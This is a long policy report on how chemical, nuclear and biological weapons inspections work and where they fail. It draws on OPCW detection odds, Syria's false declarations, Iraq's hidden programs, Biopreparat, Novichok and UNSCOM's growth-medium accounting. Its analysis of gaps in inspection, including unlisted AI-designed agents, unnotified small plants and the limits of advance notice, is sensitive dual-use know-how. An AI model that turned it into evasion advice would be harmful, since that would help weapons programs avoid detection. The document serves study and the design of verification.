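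In 2024 inspectors asked for further information after 108 of the 200 inspections, recorded 11 issues requiring further attention and found no uncertainties. They also found errors in declarations which meant that three of the OCPFs they visited did not qualify for inspection. UKNA notes that issues like the 11 more serious ones usually occur at Schedule 2 and 3 sites, where inspectors look more closely at quantities.

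The absence of uncertainties means that every inspected site produced adequate records and allowed enough access, which a careful cheat would also do. A year in which inspectors find no weapons work also proves little. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1 percent of OCPFs, about 44 plants, were hiding weapons work and that inspectors had a 20 percent chance of noticing it each time they visited one of those plants. With 137 OCPF visits a year, there would still be a 76 percent chance that they caught nobody.

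If each visit has a 20 percent chance of detecting a covert program, a plant with a 27 percent chance of being visited in ten years has a 6 percent chance of being detected in that time. The 20 percent figure is a guess, since nobody has published a reliable estimate. It could be much higher for a crude operation with poorly paid, nervous workers, and close to zero for a small production line in a building that has an ordinary explanation. Even if inspectors never missed anything, the chance of detection would be at most 27 percent, because that is the chance of a visit.

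### Challenge inspections

Challenge inspections are meant to cover the sites that routine inspections miss. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and a larger team can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. Stopping one takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, so a small group of allies cannot protect a suspect.

The UK and others have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW, but no state has requested a real one, probably for mostly political reasons. By requesting one, the accuser reveals what it knows to the suspect and may expose its source. If the suspect clears the site in time, or the inspectors go to the wrong building, the accuser has helped an offender get a clean report. The accused state can also respond by demanding access to one of the accuser's sensitive sites.

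States also have gentler options. Before a Council meeting in July 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania formally asked Sudan to clarify allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the states began a dialogue under the Council's supervision. By March 2026 the OPCW had not received a request to do more that it considered sufficiently substantiated. Routine inspections would not have helped, because Sudan had declared no relevant industrial activity for 2024. The OPCW's staff cannot open a case on their own initiative, so another government has to be willing to make the accusation.

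The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some states, because a government planning a large undeclared factory has to consider what it could remove in 12 hours. But the threat becomes less believable with every year that nobody uses it, and it was never strong against a small workshop. The accusing state has to identify a site and have a reason to suspect it, which is hard for outsiders to do when the target is a two-tonne line in a working chemical plant.

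### Where the system is strong and where it is thin

Routine inspection is most useful at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. There are only 229 of them, inspectors come fairly often, and three years of purchase, production and sales records have to be consistent. A manager who wanted to divert a listed ingredient would have to falsify several sets of records, and suppliers and customers hold matching records for some of them. This makes a declared Schedule 2 site an unattractive place to attempt a diversion, although nobody can measure how many diversions it has prevented.

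The system also builds a record of which plants exist and what they normally do. An inspector who returns after five years can ask about a new building or a product that has disappeared. Investigators can also compare a plant's declarations with a tip-off or a satellite image. Building this record is probably the main benefit of OCPF inspections, which are too rare and too brief to catch much by themselves.

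The baseline leaves out small multipurpose plants. They make many products in modest batches and are built to switch between them, which is also what a covert program would want. A plant that makes 150 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, with less than 30 tonnes of any that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, does not have to be declared. It could make the coatings company's two tonnes of weapon chemical without coming near either threshold. The OPCW could inspect it only through a challenge inspection.

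Tonnage is a poor measure of danger for very potent chemicals. In February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK said they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that is not on the schedules. The OPCW described it as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Using any amount of it to kill breaches the treaty, but the quantity needed for a poisoning would fall below any production threshold. A military program needs far more, unless AI finds it a more potent substance.

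In November 2025 the OPCW's Director-General told member states that scientific progress now allows the production of toxic chemicals that his staff never verify, and urged them to treat this as a priority. In 2024, states had already discussed highly active drug ingredients in talks on industry inspections. The OPCW working group suggested using AI to look for dangerous chemicals outside the schedules and for blind spots in the inspection system. That could help the organization update its lists, but inspectors would still need a reason to visit a plant making one of these chemicals.

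Lower thresholds would bring more small plants into the declarations. But if the number of inspectable OCPFs doubled while the OPCW still made 137 visits a year, each plant's chance of a visit within ten years would fall from 27 to 14 percent. Governments would also have to register thousands more companies, and the OPCW would have more declarations to enter into its records.

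## What declarations have missed

Plants below the tonnage thresholds do not have to be declared. Some governments have also left out weapons, sites and whole programs that they had promised to report or give up. Syria's remaining chemical arsenal, Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and the Soviet Union's biological weapons and newest nerve agents all stayed hidden for years. Inspections of declared sites did not fully expose any of them.

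### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013 under threat of US airstrikes, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to AP. A joint OPCW and UN mission then worked in the country until September 2014. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) lists what the OPCW verified, including the destruction of 13 facilities for making, mixing and filling chemical weapons.

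OPCW staff soon suspected that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the organization set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check the declaration against samples, documents and the accounts of Syrian officials. The OPCW reported that by the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not been able to verify.

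Under this questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times. It added a production facility, four research and development facilities, a substantial amount of munitions and activities involving six more chemical warfare agents, too many to have been left out by accident.

Questions alone could not uncover everything Syria had failed to declare. In November 2018, inspectors at a research center in Barzah, a district of Damascus, detected a Schedule 2 chemical. Syria never adequately explained its presence, and inspectors were still asking about it six years later. The OPCW's Executive Council had ordered two rounds of inspections a year at Barzah and a related site from late 2016. That schedule would have meant about 16 rounds by November 2024, but inspectors completed 11.

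The OPCW had no practical way to conduct a search based on its suspicions. Its staff could take samples at sites that Syria had named and ask about others, but only another government could request a challenge inspection, and none did. Syrian forces were still using chemical weapons in 2017, when they attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The last of the declared chemicals had left the country almost three years earlier.

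Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. By July 2025, the OPCW had "no doubt" that the old authorities had continuously tried to mislead it, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025). More than 100 locations may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program. By March 2026, inspectors had visited 20 locations, interviewed the former government's weapons experts and received more than 50,000 pages of documents, the OPCW told its members. A sample from one undeclared site contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another had indicators of nerve agents.

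In May 2026, inspectors searched high-priority undeclared sites and found dozens of bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, SpaceWar reported. Some of the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The human rights group SNHR reported that Syria amended its declaration again on June 15. The new government has declared another production facility, two storage facilities and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

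In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Inspectors identified more suspected weapons equipment in early November, according to Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, from Syria's state news agency. Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, from the same agency.

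Even with a cooperative government, the search is slow. Inspectors visiting 20 locations a year would need four years to visit another 80, and evidence can disappear in that time. In August 2025, former Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. When inspectors got there in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had ended up in a scrapyard. Flatoff reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because Israeli airstrikes have complicated the search.

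Russia's delegate told the UN Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and that its latest findings needed careful checking. The new Syrian government has an interest in blaming the old one. However, Assad's own officials made the 20 earlier amendments, which are strong evidence that the original declaration was false, even without information from the new government.

### What the contradictions were worth

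OPCW staff found Syria's declaration inconsistent about a decade before they could search freely for what was missing. They could do so because Syria had committed itself to a detailed account, which had to agree with purchase records, chemical residues, the number of munitions and what former staff remembered. If each comparison has a 10 percent chance of exposing a contradiction, 20 independent comparisons have an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure would be lower. A cheating state can remove a contradiction by amending its declaration, but each amendment discloses part of what it was hiding.

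A contradiction shows that the account is wrong somewhere, but it may not show what is missing or where it is. Other governments then have to act. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, seven years after the questions began, and restored them in July 2026, according to AP. SNHR points out that 19 of the 26 issues were still unresolved at the end of June. The restoration therefore rewarded the new government's cooperation rather than a finished declaration.

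### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq carried out secret nuclear work on a site that inspectors regularly visited. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared the reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year, checked the fuel and found it all there. From the early 1980s, Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the site worked on enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope a bomb needs. By 1990 Iraq was also installing enrichment equipment at an undeclared plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

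The inspectors' figures were right, but the IAEA was checking only whether declared material had gone missing, and the enrichment program did not need that material. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections at other places, but it had never used this right to search for a hidden site. It also had neither its own satellite images nor a regular supply of intelligence from governments.

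Iraq also came close to diverting declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to turn its inspected reactor fuel into a single bomb. The IAEA visited in November and again found the fuel in place, because Iraq had not yet begun to process it. The Gulf War interrupted the plan two months later. A state that diverts material just after an inspection can have months before the next one.

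Iraq hid the enrichment program for about nine years, until a military defeat led to its exposure. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider access than they had before the war, and an Iraqi defector described the work. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the program in July but did not admit to the crash program until 1995, after the official who had overseen its weapons industries fled to Jordan.

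Iraq enriched uranium partly with a technique that the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned. Much of the design information was public. Western analysts had concentrated on newer methods, so they didn't notice Iraq using this one. Iraq still had to build large plants for it, and by 1991 it had produced less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, far below weapons grade.

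### How nuclear inspectors look for what is missing

After Iraq, the IAEA's members wanted inspectors to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing inspection agreement. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. The protocol is voluntary, and a state can stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

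A state with an Additional Protocol has to report much more. It must describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research (even research that uses no nuclear material) and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report exports of specialized nuclear equipment and the factories that make certain parts, such as components for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. If a state reports that a factory made parts for 1,000 centrifuges, but its only declared enrichment plant has 600, it has to explain what happened to the parts for the other 400. A declaration that covered only nuclear material would not reveal that gap.

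Inspectors also get wider access. They can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already visiting the site. At Tuwaitha, this would have let them into the buildings next door. They can also visit other places under managed access to resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration.

Analysts decide where to look by working backwards from the weapon. They list the plausible ways a particular state could obtain bomb material, such as enriching its own uranium or extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. For each step, they work out what a hidden program would need and what traces it might leave. They then compare the state's declaration with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and the results of earlier inspections. If a state reports no enrichment research but its engineers publish papers on high-speed rotors, it is likely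 to be asked about the discrepancy.

Environmental sampling is the strongest test of such suspicions. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for uranium or plutonium particles, which may be only a thousandth of a millimeter across. The laboratory then measures each particle's isotopes, the forms of an element that differ in weight. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with 60 percent must have come from enrichment somewhere.

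In 2003, environmental sampling exposed covert nuclear work at Kalaye Electric, a company in Tehran that was supposedly a watch factory. For months, Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples there, and it renovated the building before allowing them to. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's declaration, and that autumn Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the site. The particles proved that Iran's original account was incomplete, but not that Iran had made highly enriched uranium, because some of them had probably arrived on second-hand foreign equipment.

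Samples can also contradict a state's account of when something happened. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had extracted plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Extraction removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

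2^(t/14.3) − 1,

or about 5 percent after one year and 16 percent after three. Samples from North Korea's plant pointed to several dates, so it must have extracted plutonium more than once. The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and 13 years later it tested a bomb. As in Syria, finding the contradiction did not end the program.

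Chemical inspectors have less evidence to find and less authority to look for it than nuclear inspectors do. Enriched uranium does not occur naturally and lasts for millions of years, while many chemical agents break down. The OPCW also has no equivalent of the Additional Protocol. In June 2025, airstrikes reportedly hit an Iranian facility in Karaj, next to a site that Iran had declared to the OPCW. The OPCW said it had no mandate to verify the damaged facility on-site, or even to monitor data about it, because the facility was not declared. The lack of a declaration does not mean the facility was doing anything illegal, but the OPCW's routine powers covered only the declared site, much as the IAEA's checks at Tuwaitha had been limited to declared material.

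### Biopreparat's civilian cover

The Soviet Union helped draw up the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. In the mid-1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that developed and made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make these products, but it also ran secret weapons research and built weapons production plants. It had tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, described the weapons work in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999).

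The civilian business could explain almost everything an outsider might notice. A vaccine maker needs fermenters, microbiologists, dangerous germs and containment laboratories. According to Alibek, some plants were meant to start large-scale production only if war seemed likely, so a peacetime visitor would have found spare capacity but no large stock of weapons.

Almost no international check could have caught Biopreparat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and its members began exchanging annual reports only in 1987. The Soviet reports left out the weapons program. Outsiders knew where some Biopreparat sites were but not what went on inside them, so a search for hidden buildings would have found only part of the program.

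The first strong clue came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, outside Biopreparat's network, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years some Western scientists found this plausible. In the early 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been at the time of the leak. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, which would be hard to explain if they had eaten bad meat. Foreign researchers could test the false account only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and they could visit.

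Biopreparat's weapons work stayed largely hidden for about 15 years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described the network. American and British officials who visited four sites in early 1991 saw evidence that supported his account, but their hosts denied that the work was offensive. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

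### Novichok and the limits of a list

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichok in the 1970s and were still working on them while Moscow negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute responsible, revealed the program in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, the same month negotiators finished the treaty text. The treaty's schedules did not include the new agents. Russian prosecutors charged Mirzayanov with disclosing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994.

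The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban covered Novichok agents, so Russia should have declared any stock it still held. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, none of them Novichok, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman later died from exposure to the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility and says it had no Novichok program.

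The public had known about Novichok since 1992, but the treaty's members did not add such agents to Schedule 1 until November 2019. This was their first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020. The formal procedure accounted for only about 20 months of the delay, starting with the first proposal in October 2018. Before that, governments had been reluctant to discuss the agents at all. Listing a chemical so that inspectors know to look for it also reveals to everyone else that it works as a weapon.

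Listing a chemical does bring it under Schedule 1 inspections and tight limits on production and transfers. But the new entries were out of date within three months. After Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules.

### Which failure AI design makes worse

The three failures in these cases are false declarations, undeclared sites and unlisted items, and one program can involve more than one. AI design probably matters least for false declarations. Assad's officials had bombs, buildings and chemicals to hide, and better design software would not have removed any of them. AI might help a cheat keep false records consistent, and it could also help the OPCW compare those records with 50,000 pages of seized documents, but neither use would change the residues in a building.

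AI makes undeclared sites somewhat harder to find if it reduces the people, experiments or space a program needs. The effect would be small for a program like Iraq's, which needed large plants regardless of who designed the equipment. It could be larger for biological work, since a network like Biopreparat needed thousands of scientists, any of whom might defect.

AI design makes the problem of unlisted items much worse. Governments took 27 years to list a group of agents after a chemist described them publicly. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software generated 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, and no committee could review chemicals one at a time at that speed. The schedules can cover whole families of related chemicals, which helps, but AI can also search outside those families. A state that already has a proven agent may see little reason to risk developing a new one, but a program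 whose main aim is to avoid inspection needs only one candidate that works.

Unlisted items also leave inspectors with fewer contradictions to find. If the coatings company's two hidden tonnes were an unlisted chemical, its government would be breaking the treaty by allowing the work, but every entry in the plant's declaration could still be true, and inspectors could question every declared figure without catching the company in a lie.

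## How much access inspectors need

When every figure in a declaration is true, inspectors can find hidden work only by seeing more of the site. How much they see depends on what the inspected state allows. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to accept whatever access the UN Security Council demanded. Other states negotiate the terms of inspection before they join a treaty and bargain hard to protect commercial and military secrets.

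### Monitoring a whole country's industry

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, including sites Iraq had not declared. They could copy any record, interview staff, photograph sites from the air and send samples abroad for analysis. UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, called these powers unprecedented in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

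Destroying the weapons still left Iraq with factories and engineers that could make more. The Security Council therefore approved a plan to monitor the country's dual-use industry, which Iraq accepted only in late 1993. The plan combined several methods:

- Inspectors made an inventory of the dual-use equipment and materials at each site and compared it with Iraq's declarations.
- They put tags on important machines, so that they could tell if someone had moved or swapped one. In 1994 they were still testing some of the tags and sensors, UNSCOM (1994) reported.
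- Cameras watched some production and storage sites between visits.
- Teams based in Baghdad visited without notice, and Iraqi officials usually learned the destination when the inspectors arrived.
- From 1996, both Iraq and the exporting country had to notify the UN of dual-use shipments. Inspectors could then check the goods at the border and again where Iraq used them.

The methods compensated for one another's limits. A camera could show that a fermenter was running but not what was in it, so an inspector could take a sample. Import notices could identify machines that arrived after the inventory.

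At the coatings company, inspectors would be much more likely to arrive while the hidden line is running if they gave no notice. Suppose the line runs on 20 of the year's 250 working days. A single surprise visit would have an 8 percent chance of falling on one of those days, and a year of monthly visits would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With the OPCW's five days' notice, the chance could be close to zero, because the managers could pause the line until the inspectors had left. But monthly visits to all 4,441 plants in the company's category would require more than 53,000 inspections a year, and the OPCW made 137 in 2024. UNSCOM's monitoring center had up to 100 staff for Iraq alone.

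UNMOVIC concluded that the system worked as a deterrent. Iraq secretly continued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, but stopped them once monitoring was running. It resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC had an interest in praising the system, but the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, also found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

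### What unrestricted access missed

The same inspectors spent almost four years visiting biological weapons plants without proving what they were. The main plant, Al Hakam, stood in the desert southwest of Baghdad, and Iraq called it a civilian facility for products such as protein for animal feed. UNSCOM first inspected it in September 1991 and found air defenses, bunker-like buildings and a weak business case, but a laboratory found no trace of biological agents in the samples. The inspectors also assumed that nobody would make dangerous germs in a plant with so few safety features, though Iraqi scientists later said they had accepted the risk.

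A vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, in Baghdad, was even harder to recognize. A foreign company had built it to protect livestock from foot-and-mouth disease, and Iraq had used it for weapons work only briefly, in 1990. The inspectors realized it could make biological agents, but they saw no changes to its original design and judged it legitimate.

Foreign intelligence did not help much. UNMOVIC found that none of the suspected biological sites that governments named to the inspectors had been part of the program, and the governments had not named Al Hakam or Al Dawrah. In October 1991, inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that they believed were chemical weapons but that Iraq had made for biological agents.

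The inspectors' access let them see a lot, but they often could not tell what it meant. UNMOVIC noted that all production equipment in biology is dual-use and that no feature of it points unambiguously to weapons work.

### The missing growth medium

UNSCOM made its breakthrough by counting supplies of growth medium, a nutrient on which bacteria grow. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections, and factories use it in bulk. Iraq admitted that it had imported very large quantities in 1988. It said the health ministry needed the medium for hospital laboratories, according to the inspectors' account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

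Labels on packaging in Iraq led the inspectors to a foreign supplier, which told them what types and amounts it had sold, so they didn't have to rely on Iraq's figures. Giving a false answer was risky for Iraqi officials because they knew that inspectors were talking to suppliers but didn't know exactly what the inspectors had learned.

The usual figures for the balance are:

39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes unaccounted for.

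Sources differ on how much was missing. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives 42 tonnes imported and 22 found unused, leaving 20 missing. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors*, a 1995 press report, gives 17 tonnes. By either figure, more than 40 percent of the imports were unaccounted for.

A gap of 20 tonnes would not be suspicious at the coatings company, which handles so much material that its records can be wrong by that much in a year without any diversion. Iraq imported only 39 tonnes, so if its import records were accurate to within 5 percent, measurement error would explain only about two tonnes of the 17-tonne gap. Hospitals could not explain the rest, because the inspectors estimated that they used less than 200 kilograms a year, a rate at which 39 tonnes would have lasted almost two centuries.

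A vaccine maker could also have used the missing medium, so it did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. But Iraq had committed itself to the hospital story and had no civilian industry that could plausibly have used so much. It also badly wanted the Security Council to lift economic sanctions, which the inspectors' reports were preventing. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons.

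### What the defector added

Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan the following month. Iraq had made its first admission about the biological program more than a month before he left, although popular accounts sometimes credit him with exposing it. His defection revealed how incomplete that admission was. Iraq expected him to talk, so it led the inspectors to a chicken farm where it said he had hidden documents. It then admitted using Al Dawrah and another civilian site, and filling 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents.

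The new information also exposed mistakes by the inspectors, and in October UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that it would have to revise some of its assessments. *Disarmament* (UNSCOM, 1999) acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" UNSCOM for four years, and that UNSCOM's earlier positive conclusions were generally based on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

The material balance for growth medium showed that Iraq's account was false and how large the hidden activity might be. It could not show which buildings Iraq had used or whether Iraq had filled any bombs. Inspectors learned that from Iraq's admissions after the defection, and they could then take samples in the right places. In 1996 they found anthrax spores at Al Hakam's dump sites.

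### How gaps became imaginary stockpiles

The success of 1995 made other gaps easier to misread. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons, along with the records that could have proved their destruction. UNSCOM reported in 1999 that it could not draw up a biological material balance because it had no firm figures for production or destruction.

Physical evidence accounted for most of the bombs, but not all. Iraq said it had destroyed all 157 at a firing range. UNSCOM verified the remains of 24, and UNMOVIC accounted for another 104 in 2003, when Iraq dug up the site again. The other 29 were still missing when the inspectors had to leave. Iraq might have kept them, or their fragments might not yet have been found.

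Other gaps appeared only in documents. One that inspectors saw in 1998 implied that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent was unaccounted for. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 that nobody should jump to the conclusion that this material existed, although he could not rule it out.

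The US government was much more confident. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002) stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell cited Iraq's failure to account for its anthrax as part of the case for war. A month later, as the invasion approached, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* filled 173 pages with questions Iraq had not settled.

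The stockpiles did not exist. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991, and that UN inspectors had overseen the destruction of most of its remaining chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found research that it thought could have helped Iraq restart a biological program, but no direct evidence that Iraq had used its own growth medium to make anthrax after 1991.

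A gap is useful evidence only if it would be unlikely without a violation. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is hiding something. If the gap in Iraq's growth medium had a 90 percent chance of appearing with a weapons program and a 5 percent chance without one, Bayes' rule would raise the analyst's estimate to 89 percent. The later gaps were weaker evidence because records were likely to be missing whether Iraq had kept the weapons or secretly destroyed them. If those chances were 95 and 80 percent, the estimate would rise only to 34 percent. These numbers are guesses, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values.

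Governments also cared about what the missing material could be. The Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists 412.5 tonnes of bulk chemical agent left after the Gulf War, with 1.5 tonnes unaccounted for. The gap was less than 0.4 percent of the total, but it mattered because the missing agent was VX, and 1.5 tonnes of VX would be extremely dangerous. No inspection could have accounted for all of it once the records were gone.

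Requiring Iraq to prove its innocence was reasonable, given its history. But a state that has destroyed its records may be unable to do so even when it is telling the truth. When records are missing, the best response is usually more inspection. In March 2003 more than 200 UNMOVIC staff were in Iraq, and the excavation that had accounted for 104 bombs was still under way.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

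Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention required its members' consent, since no victorious coalition could impose them. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and Western governments, which thought the weapons had little military value, settled for a ban without them. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

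The discovery of the Iraqi and Soviet programs made members reconsider. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations and a new organization to carry them out. The proposed visits were far weaker than UNSCOM's, and in some ways weaker than the OPCW's:

| | UNSCOM in Iraq | OPCW at the coatings plant | Random visits under the draft protocol |
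|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Anywhere | Declared site | Declared site |
| Notice | Usually none | At least 5 days | About 2 weeks |
| Length | No fixed limit | 24 hours, unless both sides extend it | About 2 days |
| Records | Inspectors could copy any | Inspectors need consent to take copies | Host decides what to show |
| Samples | Any, with analysis abroad | On request; site staff take them | Only if the host offers |

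Even these terms alarmed drug companies, especially in the United States. A company's most valuable property may be a microbial strain and the knowledge of how best to grow it. A chemical sample can reveal what a product contains, but a rival could grow its own supply from any living cells in a biological sample. Companies also feared that a visit would start rumors about weapons work, which could hurt a vaccine maker even if the inspectors found nothing.

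Several countries, including Britain, Canada and Brazil, tested the idea with trial visits to vaccine plants, laboratories and drug factories. The organizers generally concluded that managed access, which chemical companies also use, could protect trade secrets while letting visitors judge whether a site matched its declaration. But the hosts had volunteered and had nothing illegal to hide, so although the trials showed that companies could tolerate visits, they did not show that visits would detect a violation.

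The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the measures would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Both objections had some merit. UNSCOM had missed the weapons work at Al Dawrah despite having far more access than the protocol offered. Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every violation. It would have created a baseline of declarations that inspectors and governments could compare with other evidence, and given members a regular way to ask questions. The talks collapsed, and the negotiating group has not met since 2001.

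In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up the current working group, whose agenda includes compliance and verification. The group can recommend legally binding measures, but only by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation. Its August 2026 report was purely procedural. At that point the group had one more session scheduled and had not agreed on a system of inspection.

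President Donald Trump proposed in September 2025 that the United States lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software could help analysts compare reports, trade data and scientific papers. But the convention has no binding declarations and no inspectors to supply reliable data from inside plants, so an AI system would start with much less information than UNSCOM had.

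### Detection against disclosure

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote about 3D printing, argue that two features of a technology explain why states accept inspections for some technologies and refuse them for others.

The access inspectors need depends partly on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The harder the two are to tell apart, the more intrusive the inspection has to be. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, so other states can count battleships from a distance. A vaccine plant may look the same whether or not it makes weapons, so inspectors have to go inside.

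The other factor is integration, Vaynman and Volpe's term for how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more widely a country uses it, the more secrets an inspector might learn by accident. Nuclear plants are fairly isolated from other industry and the armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about anything else. Drones may share parts, suppliers and engineers with many other products, so an inspector at a drone factory could learn about those too.

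| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for a treaty | Warships: states can often monitor from a distance |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | Biotechnology since 1953, drones since 2006: worst prospects |

They call the last combination a "dead zone," because inspections weak enough for states to accept would be too weak to verify the agreement.

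To test the argument, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the Industrial Revolution. They used a written codebook to rate each as high or low on both features. Some technologies changed over time, which produced 29 cases. They then examined treaties, failed negotiations and declassified documents to see whether the predicted problems had hindered agreement.

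The five cases in the dead zone were biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe counted only one agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, and treated its lack of verification as support for their theory.

The most persuasive evidence comes from cases where a technology changed while the rival states stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Military missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still used large open launch pads, so the two countries could agree on limits without on-site inspections.

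In space technology, by contrast, peaceful and hostile uses became harder to tell apart. Early satellites had a few distinct uses, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. American officials repeatedly cited verification as a problem, and a 1984 report to Congress warned that inspections could expose sensitive information.

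The test has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe knew how the negotiations had ended when they rated the technologies, and many ratings required judgment. Five cases are also too few to establish that agreement in the dead zone is impossible. It is debatable whether the biological convention supports the theory, since a treaty without inspectors could equally be evidence that states can agree on a ban without solving verification. The theory is more convincing about why inspections are weak than about whether states will sign a treaty.

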